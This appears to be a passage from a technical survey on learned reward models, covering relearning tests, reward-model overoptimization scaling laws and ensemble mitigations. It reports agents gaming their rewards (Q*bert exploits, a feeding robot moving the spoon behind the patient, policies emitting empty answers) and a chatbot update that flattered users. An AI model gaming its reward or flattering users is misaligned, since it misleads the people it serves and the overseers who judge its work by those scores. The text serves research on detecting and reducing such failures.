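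In Q\*bert, the agent averaged 32,346 points, against 800 for the best recording, by repeatedly luring an enemy named Coily off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. Leike and colleagues had warned that loopholes can be hard to tell apart from creative solutions that people would welcome, and this trick happened to earn points in the actual game. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward tracked the game score less closely in both Q\*bert and Hero than in the games where it extrapolated well, so this check would not have predicted that the Q\*bert agent would succeed and the Hero agent would score nothing.

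## Simulated running and a two-room world: what makes relearning fail

The Atari experiment showed that new agents sometimes fail on a frozen reward model, but it did not show what makes failure more likely. McKinney and colleagues ran the relearning test many times in simpler settings. They varied how long an agent trained between rounds of labeling in one setting and how many networks supplied the reward in another.

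The researchers call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, because its behavior supplies the clips that the judge compares. The relearner is the new, randomly initialized agent in the relearning test. They score both agents by the true reward, which neither agent receives. Most earlier papers reported only the sampler's performance.

### A better sampler and a worse relearner

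HalfCheetah is a standard simulated robot with one front leg and one back leg. Its true reward is a weighted sum of forward speed and a penalty for effort. A program judged pairs of 50-step clips, choosing between them with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the true reward. Each run used 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds, and the reward model and the sampler were trained further in every round.

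The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same, so the sampler trained for about 20,000 steps between rounds at the low end and 160,000 at the high end. They ran the whole procedure ten times for each amount of training, then trained five relearners on each resulting reward model.

Samplers with more training earned more true reward, but the relearners that used their reward models earned less. A developer who compared these reward models by the sampler's performance would have picked the ones that worked worst for training a new agent.

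This is a little surprising given the Atari results, because a sampler that trains longer between rounds has more time to find exploits for the judge to correct.

McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the clips. In a dataset from a 1-million-step run, the clips covered the range of true reward fairly well, but in one from an 8-million-step run, they clustered near the top. A sampler with that much training runs well most of the time, so most comparisons are between two good runs. The reward model learns to tell fast running from slightly faster running, but gets few examples of the stages between flailing and running. A relearner starts by flailing, and if the scores for those stages are close to arbitrary, it may never reach the behavior that the model scores accurately.

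The researchers present this as a hypothesis. A more direct test would be to add clips of clumsy movement to the 8-million-step dataset, keep the total number of comparisons the same, and check whether the relearners recover.

### Beginner behavior in the training data

*EvIL*, a later paper by Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), offers some indirect support. It reports similar failures in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In the version studied, a network learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for behavior that looks like the expert's. New agents trained with the final network as their reward did much worse than the expert, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the new agents' true reward was negative.

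To fix this, the researchers trained five networks against five learners and averaged the networks' scores. They also kept all the learners' past behavior in the training data and occasionally replaced a learner with a randomly initialized one. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did much better.

The fresh learners seem to have mattered most. With five learners in Ant, the correlation between learned and true reward was 0.14 under the standard method. Adding only the fresh learners raised it to 0.63, and adding only the past behavior raised it to 0.43. A larger reward network lowered the correlation to −0.02, so too little capacity was probably not the problem. The benefit of fresh learners fits the explanation for HalfCheetah, since each one puts a beginner's mistakes back into the data. But the researchers measured the correlation on states that the learners visited, so it is weaker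 evidence than a new agent's true reward would be.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ran nearly the reverse of the HalfCheetah experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In three simulated robot tasks, including a version of HalfCheetah, they trained a reward model only on random movements, froze it and let the agent keep learning. On average over ten runs, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, although the reward model's data contained hardly any competent behavior. When the true reward is as simple as forward speed minus effort, a network trained on clumsy movement can apparently extrapolate to skilled movement.

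Two differences made this test easier. The agents had already trained on the same random movements, so they didn't start from scratch, and the reward model learned from numerical rewards, which carry more information than comparisons. Even so, one of the ten Ant agents exploited errors in its frozen reward model. The agent's predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

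### The two-room world

McKinney and colleagues also built a 20-by-20 grid environment, small enough for them to inspect every score. A wall with a doorway two cells wide divides the grid into an inside room and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampler usually stayed inside, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little information about the outside room.

The network's only input was the agent's current cell, with a separate input unit for each cell. Training never adjusts the weights attached to a cell that appears in no clip, so that cell's score depends heavily on their random initial values. Some of these cells get high scores by chance, which the researchers call reward delusions. A single delusion can ruin a relearner if it is higher than every score inside, because the agent can keep returning to that cell.

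In this environment, the researchers calculated the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so bad luck in exploration can't explain its failures. The relearner will find any delusion whose learned reward is high enough to justify walking there.

In 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The researchers then trained an ensemble of five networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, put the outputs on a common scale and used their average as the reward. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

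Averaging helps because different networks overrate different cells. If the five networks' errors are independent and equally variable, averaging divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the largest error among the roughly 200 cells outside is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for one network. For the average of five, it is about 1.2 of one network's standard deviations above the mean.

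The ensemble lowered the false peaks in the outside room below the scores inside, which was enough even though it had no better information about the outside room. It would not have helped if all five networks had overrated the same cell. That is a more serious worry for language models, because the members of an ensemble may share most of their training.

McKinney and colleagues did not see clear harm from extra sampler training in a separate grid world of 10 by 10 cells, where the agent earned 10 points for reaching a corner. More training improved both the samplers and the relearners at first, then made little difference, and the relearners stayed slightly ahead. But after 400,000 steps, the learned reward began to move away from the true one, as measured by EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences that can't affect the best policy.

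The researchers suggest that partial failures are rare in such a small world, where the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. They may be right, but the evidence for the finding about sampler training still comes from only one robot with an unusually simple reward.

### Does a reward model need to train new agents?

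McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't be used to train a new agent, the method hasn't really learned a reward function. At most, it has learned a policy from preferences, with the reward network as a training aid. Unlike the old sampler, a reward model is supposed to let a developer later use a stronger training algorithm or a different kind of agent, or move the task to a new environment.

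They also concede that the developer can keep the sampler and throw away the reward model if the sampler works passably well in the environment where it trained and nobody needs it to work anywhere else.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that a reward model should be accurate near the current policy, even if that makes it less accurate elsewhere. In a simple navigation task, they found that common ways of choosing clips for the judge often selected behavior that the agent was no longer likely to produce. Choosing recent clips instead led to a better agent. The resulting learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did, which may have made it more useful for training. In simulated locomotion tasks, performance got worse when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the clips from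 the agent's whole history.

Relearners and samplers therefore conflict over how to use a labeling budget. Labeled clips of old, clumsy behavior may be just what a relearner needs, but they are mostly wasted on a sampler that no longer behaves that way. Hu and colleagues' advice makes sense for someone who wants one good agent and can keep collecting labels until that agent is finished.

It is harder to apply to the usual way of training a language model. Developers want a better policy than the base policy that supplied the responses, so they can't just keep the base policy. They have to improve on it by optimizing against the reward model, often after labeling has stopped.

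### Wrong features and good policies

A reward model can also be badly wrong outside its training data and still train a good agent. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks on an expert's play to predict the true reward. In one task, an agent moves around a small grid and earns 1 point for reaching a goal block, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner.

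The network learned to give a score of 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 when one was. This rule works on the expert's play because the agent covers the block on reaching it. The researchers confirmed the rule by altering images. When they erased the goal block, the score was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they put a block in each corner, the score was about 0 even as the agent reached one of them.

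They then used the network to train new agents in a version of the task with two goal blocks. The network's scores no longer matched the true reward, but the agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a block scored about 0 and everything else scored slightly less, so reaching a block was still the best available choice. Michaud and colleagues point out that this was lucky. If the grid had contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, the network would have rewarded the agent for going to it, and the agent's true reward would have been zero.

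Their Atari results are less encouraging than the grid results, and they show how hard it is to predict a policy from the features a network uses. In Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, it relied on a much more sensible feature, the position of the ball. The researchers removed the score display from both games and trained new agents. In Seaquest, the learned reward became very noisy, yet the agent trained on it scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. In Breakout, the learned reward barely changed, but the agent trained on it scored only 90, compared with 259 for the true reward. Relative to the true reward, the Breakout agent did worse than the Seaquest agent, even though its reward network used the more sensible feature.

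An error in a reward model does little harm if the best behavior the agent can reach still gets the highest score. This was the case in the grid with two goals, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found three simulated robot tasks where it was not. They trained each reward model on more than 52,000 comparisons, tested it on new pairs from the same distribution, and then used it to train agents.

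| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The training algorithm had successfully optimized the learned reward. In every task, the failing agents earned more of it than the agents trained on the true reward did.

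In nearly all the clips of the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon toward the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, when it should have favored a smaller distance between them. Both values fall as the spoon approaches from the front. Past the mouth, however, the difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the agent got more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

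This complicates the explanation for HalfCheetah. Tien and colleagues made their clips by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions, so the data ranged from skilled to very poor behavior. But covering the range of true reward was not enough, because the data also needed examples of the specific mistakes that the reward model would otherwise encourage. Those mistakes are hard to list in advance.

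### Relearning tests since 2023

Researchers leave out relearning tests partly because they can require a lot of resources. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. It argues that training any policy in its environments would take too many resources, and that a ranking test is more informative because it covers all the trajectories, not only those with the highest scores. Ranking is a reasonable way to measure overall agreement, but it can miss errors on behavior that is rare in the test set, such as the feeding robot's.

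Some tests had good results, including most of those on the repaired rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards as Python programs, using a few expert demonstrations and some examples of random behavior. For the BabyAI grid tasks, they finished each program before training an agent on it. In eight of the nine tasks they highlight, agents trained on these programs did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the ninth, which involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

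In BabyAI, the agent receives the true reward only when it succeeds, which makes that reward hard to learn from and therefore a fairly weak standard of comparison. Still, the result suggests that a learned reward doesn't have to be fragile. A short program has no random starting weights to produce mistakenly high rewards in unfamiliar states. It can contain a wrong rule, but a person can read the program to check for one.

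A good score on the intended task doesn't rule out a harmful error either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a simulated robot that could sometimes open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further on Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores camera images. Its success rate rose by 10 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 11. When they instead used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2.

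The robot started from a trained policy, so this was not a relearning test. A relearning test would have missed the same problem, though, if it had reported only success. Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot arm. Those trained on Robometer failed by opening the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on task completion.

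## Language models optimized against a gold reward model

In a robot simulation, researchers can compute the true reward of every agent they train. For a language model, they would have to pay people to judge responses throughout training, which is expensive. To study the problem more cheaply, some researchers take comparisons that people have already judged and change the text so that it differs more from the reward model's training data. Others use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of human judges.

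### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The prompts (the texts to summarize) and the summaries were in English, like the model's training data. The researchers then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German and kept the original labels.

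They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A reward model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the response it scores higher, and its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
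| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would get 50%, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the prompts removed about 9%. The larger loss from changed responses is a problem for policy optimization, because training changes the responses but not the prompts. However, some of the drop may come from the translation software, which can blur real differences between two summaries.

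In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. As they changed more of each response, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was most overconfident about mildly unfamiliar responses. A policy that drifts from its starting point passes through this mildly unfamiliar region first. On badly scrambled responses, the reward model's confidence also fell sharply, and its calibration was better than on the original text, though it's unclear whether the human labels still apply to text that scrambled. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words.

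The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, using a measure that treats a pair as familiar when its scores are high. Given an ordinary pair and a pair with translated responses, the measure picked out the translated one about 73% of the time. It would probably do badly at detecting overoptimization, because an overrated response has a high score and would therefore look familiar.

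In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that a reward model was less accurate on responses from better versions of a chatbot, even though it had been trained on comparisons from all the versions. It agreed with the judges on 74% of comparisons between the earliest version's responses, 70% when best-of-n had selected the responses, and 67% when the responses came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

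Distribution shift explains at most part of this. Two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. The reward model had also trained on comparisons from all three sources, although very good responses were rarer in its data.

The reward model's accuracy declines on high-quality responses, where errors do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance after optimization depends on how accurately the reward model judges these responses, while most earlier analyses relied on its error across all responses. A reward model with 74% accuracy on ordinary pairs may be much less accurate on the pairs that matter late in training.

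### A reward model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens to the policy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

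They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The labels were correct by definition because the gold score was the true reward, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores had to come from what the proxy failed to learn.

On average, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. For a proxy with 12 million parameters, the top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Scores on individual prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over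 many prompts. Most people would probably prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold model is imperfect too.

### Where the two curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the base policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the base policy's average gold reward to zero and found that these two formulas fit the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

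Here α describes how quickly the true reward grows at first and β how quickly that growth declines. Both depend on the proxy and must be fitted separately for each method. The second formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the base policy.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d at the peak = α / 2β, and R at the peak = α² / 4β

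The gain is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1), and R at the peak = β × exp(α/β − 1)

In this case the gain is gone at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The true reward then peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or about 150 draws) for best-of-n and at d = 7.4 (55 nats) for reinforcement learning. Underestimating β by 10% would move the predicted peak from 4 nats to 4.9 for best-of-n, and from 55 nats to 106 for reinforcement learning. A developer who wanted to stop at the peak would need a very good estimate of β, which requires the true reward.

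The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats) well. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that fit and extrapolated best. Neither formula comes from a theory of how reward models fail. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

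### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold reward. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters in the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, so only β had to change.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A proxy trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over those comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

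Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws per prompt. They repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong.

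The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. This is slow growth, as going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with correct labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between runs, compared with 80.3% for a formula in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root.

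Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to the base policy can't be very selective. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model the comparisons provide no information about any other responses. The researchers conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Real reward models do generalize to new responses, so this model's close fit is somewhat surprising.

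Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by comparing their usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that more capable policies don't exploit a reward model more.

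A stronger KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. It also made training settle closer to the base policy, which the researchers compare to stopping early. They warn that the lack of improvement in the gold score may depend heavily on the training settings. If the result holds, the penalty can't raise the peak gold score, but it can keep a policy from going past the peak, provided somebody knows where it is.

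Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit in nats that suits one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Is the fall caused by distribution shift?

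A proxy could overstate the true reward simply because its scores are noisy. Suppose each proxy score is the true reward plus random noise. A response with a very high score probably has some of each, a high true reward and lucky noise. If the true reward and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves, then

expected true reward = average + (score's lead over the average) × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

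When the true reward and the noise in the proxy have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward only 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above has an expected true reward 4 points above. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This kind of noise makes the proxy overestimate the reward of high-scoring responses, but optimizing the proxy never lowers the expected true reward.

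Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that something other than regressional error was involved. They expect that the main cause was the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which covers failures outside the training data. On this reading, regressional error affects α, and distribution shift mostly affects β.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also calculates how much fresh labels could help. If developers cover a distance d in k equal stages, retrain the reward model on fresh labels before each one, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives a final reward that is higher by βd log k. Fresh labels would therefore reduce the loss from distribution shift but not the regressional loss. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the predicted reward would grow without limit.

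Whether a fall in true reward implies distribution shift depends on the noise in the reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if this noise is independent of true reward and has heavy enough tails, the expected true reward of responses scoring above a cutoff returns to the base average as the cutoff rises. True reward can then rise and fall without any distribution shift. The scores they measured were light-tailed, which makes this explanation less likely for current reward models.

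Independent noise also can't explain a policy that ends up worse than the base policy. Among responses whose scores contain the same amount of noise, a better response always has a higher score, so selecting for high scores can't lower the average true reward. This is true at every noise level, and therefore overall. It holds for best-of-n and for the best policy under a KL penalty, whatever the distribution of the noise. If either does worse than the base policy, the reward model's errors must be related to quality, as with the bad response that got the top score in the three-response example.

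However, a reward model's errors can be related to response quality without any distribution shift. In the contest Yano and colleagues describe, best-of-n results get worse only because incorrect answers have more variable scores than correct ones. Kwa and colleagues think the assumption that errors are independent of quality probably fails in practice. So the fall in the gold score doesn't prove that the responses had left the training data.

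The responses selected by best-of-n hadn't left the reward model's training distribution entirely, since every candidate came from the base policy. The largest training set had 90,000 pairs, or 180,000 responses, of which about 180 should have been in the top thousandth for their prompts and only about three in the top 60,000th. Best-of-n therefore moves into a region where labels are very scarce, and reinforcement learning can reach responses that the base policy would practically never write.

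Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, instead calls overoptimization a problem of measurement rather than generalization. This view fits some cases well, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The update flattered users and agreed with almost anything. According to Lambert, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards during training. Those ratings measured the wrong thing, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have encouraged flattery.

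This explanation fits the gold-model experiments less well, because their labels measured exactly the right thing. An Anthropic experiment that Lambert also discusses raises the same difficulty. The researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimized policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later drifted apart, with the model not used for optimization giving lower scores. Both models were trained to predict the same judges' preferences, so the gap must come from how they generalized. If the two models shared some mistakes, the gap would understate the generalization error.

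*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes failures to two causes. One is strong optimization, which pushes policies into regions with little training data. The other is that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. More data from the unfamiliar region would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

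### Empty answers and other recent cases

Newer kinds of reward model show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rewards from checking each answer against a list of written criteria. In a medical run, the gold score on a separate set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

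A more extreme failure involves process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained two of them from the same language model on the same mathematical solutions. The supervised one learned from existing labels marking the first wrong step, while the unsupervised one learned from a language model's own estimates of where the mistakes were.

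The two reward models were practically identical at choosing among eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, but they behaved very differently as rewards for reinforcement learning. Under the supervised model, a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed after about 30 of the planned 532 rounds of training. A policy of the same size that specialized in mathematics collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds, and a smaller policy lasted several hundred. After the collapse, the policies gave empty or nearly empty answers, which the reward model scored at about 0.65. Neither a small KL penalty nor an added reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems prevented the collapse.

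Both mathematics policies finished training against the unsupervised reward model with no sign of such exploits. The general-purpose policy found one after about 100 rounds. It wrote a single correct opening step and stopped. For example, on a problem with an absolute value, it split the equation into its two cases and solved neither. The reward model scored such answers between 0.94 and 0.99.

Only the empty answers look like distribution shift. The reward for a solution was approximately the lowest score of any of its steps, so a policy could avoid the risk of a bad step by stopping after one safe one. The reward model scored that step correctly, and the fault was in the rule for combining the scores. An empty answer, by contrast, contains no correct step to reward. The labeled solutions presumably included few if any empty ones, so nothing in the data would have lowered their score. Independent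 noise can't explain the empty answers either, because a policy that answers nothing is worse than the one it started from.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third reward model with the supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised model. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead exploited this reward model by writing the whole solution as one long step. The researchers infer that which exploit the policy finds depends more on the labels than on the training method. A developer who compared the original two reward models only by best-of-8 would have had no warning that one of them would fail within 50 rounds.

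### Every policy could already write

None of these studies trained an agent from scratch. Gao and colleagues started with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers, and Gadetsky and colleagues started with pretrained Qwen2.5 models. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy; they only selected or reweighted responses from an existing one. A policy that starts where the reward model is reasonably accurate can be expected to improve at first, but an agent trained from scratch may never show that initial improvement.

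The fitted formulas can't fill the gap, because they describe policies that moved away from the base policy by optimizing the proxy score. A language model with random weights would be much farther from the base policy than any peak in the gold score, but it wouldn't have got there by optimization. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can also move a long way in directions that affect neither reward.

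Another result from Anthropic's 2022 work comes closest to testing a policy whose outputs are unfamiliar to the reward model from the start. Nearly all of the comparisons were between responses from models with 52 billion parameters, but the researchers also used the reward models to train policies more than fifty times smaller, whose writing was quite different. These small policies still improved, although their training was less stable. This is encouraging about moderate distribution shift, but even the small policies had learned to write before being trained against the reward model.

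An untrained language model would produce nearly random tokens. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the high scores were more spread out than in a bell curve. They couldn't rule out a heavy tail for this kind of text. A policy that started from random tokens would first learn from whichever random sequences happened to score well.

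## Ensembles: several reward models scoring the same behavior

Developers can't tell from a single reward model which of its high scores are mistakes. They can get some warning by training several reward models on the same comparisons and checking where the scores differ. The comparisons constrain how each network scores familiar behavior, because a network that ranked those responses badly would have a high loss. On unfamiliar behavior, each network's scores depend partly on chance factors, such as its initial weights and the order of its training data.

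Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters each to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points, so an ordinary test would barely have distinguished the models. But when two models built on different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time, though some of these were presumably near ties. The models' rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning moved a policy away from its starting point, especially under a weak KL penalty.

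### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble needs a rule for turning its members' scores into one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three. The first takes the mean of the scores, and the second takes the minimum. The third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

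The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ is a number the developers choose.

In the three-response example, a single reward model gave the worthless response C a score of 1.0, above the 0.7 for the best response, B. Suppose five networks all score B correctly but give C scores of 1.0, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean is 0.36, the minimum is −0.2 and the variance is 0.17, so all three rules now favor B. Other sets of scores separate the rules, as this table shows with λ = 0.5:

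| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, members disagree | 1.0, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| C, one extreme score | 3.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C, members agree | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A new response worth 0.9 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

One extreme score is enough to raise the mean for C above 0.7, but the other two rules still reject C. However, the minimum would also reject a new response that is better than B if one network scored it too low. When all five networks give C a score of 1.0, every rule selects C, and raising λ wouldn't help because the variance is zero.

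Taking the minimum also requires the networks' scores to be on a common scale, which training on comparisons alone doesn't ensure. If one network scored every response to a prompt five points lower than the others, its score would nearly always be the minimum, and the ensemble would amount to that network alone. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

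### Five networks against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in the setting that Gao and colleagues introduced, with a large gold reward model in place of human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels because human judges disagree at about that rate. They trained five proxy reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The main proxies had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

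With best-of-n and correct labels, all three rules raised the final gold score about 30% above the average for the five reward models used singly. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization even at 12,500 draws, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

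The researchers also tracked how much the five networks disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved toward responses that some of the networks overrated, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little. Taking the minimum score and penalizing variance among the scores both still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

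### Paying for one network instead of five

Five separate reward models take about five times as much memory and computation as one, and all of them have to score every response during reinforcement learning. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not fit even three separate 7-billion-parameter models into their reinforcement learning runs. They compared two designs that use less memory and computation by sharing most of the network.

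A reward model consists of a large pretrained trunk, which turns text into features, and a small final layer, or head, which turns the features into a score. The members of an ensemble can share the trunk and have separate heads. They can also have separate low-rank adapters, which make small changes to the trunk. An adapter keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers rather than 16.8 million.

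If the trunk has T parameters, each head has H and each set of adapters has D, an ensemble of k members needs:

| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(T + H) |
| Shared trunk, separate heads | T + kH |
| Shared trunk, separate heads and adapters | T + kH + kD |

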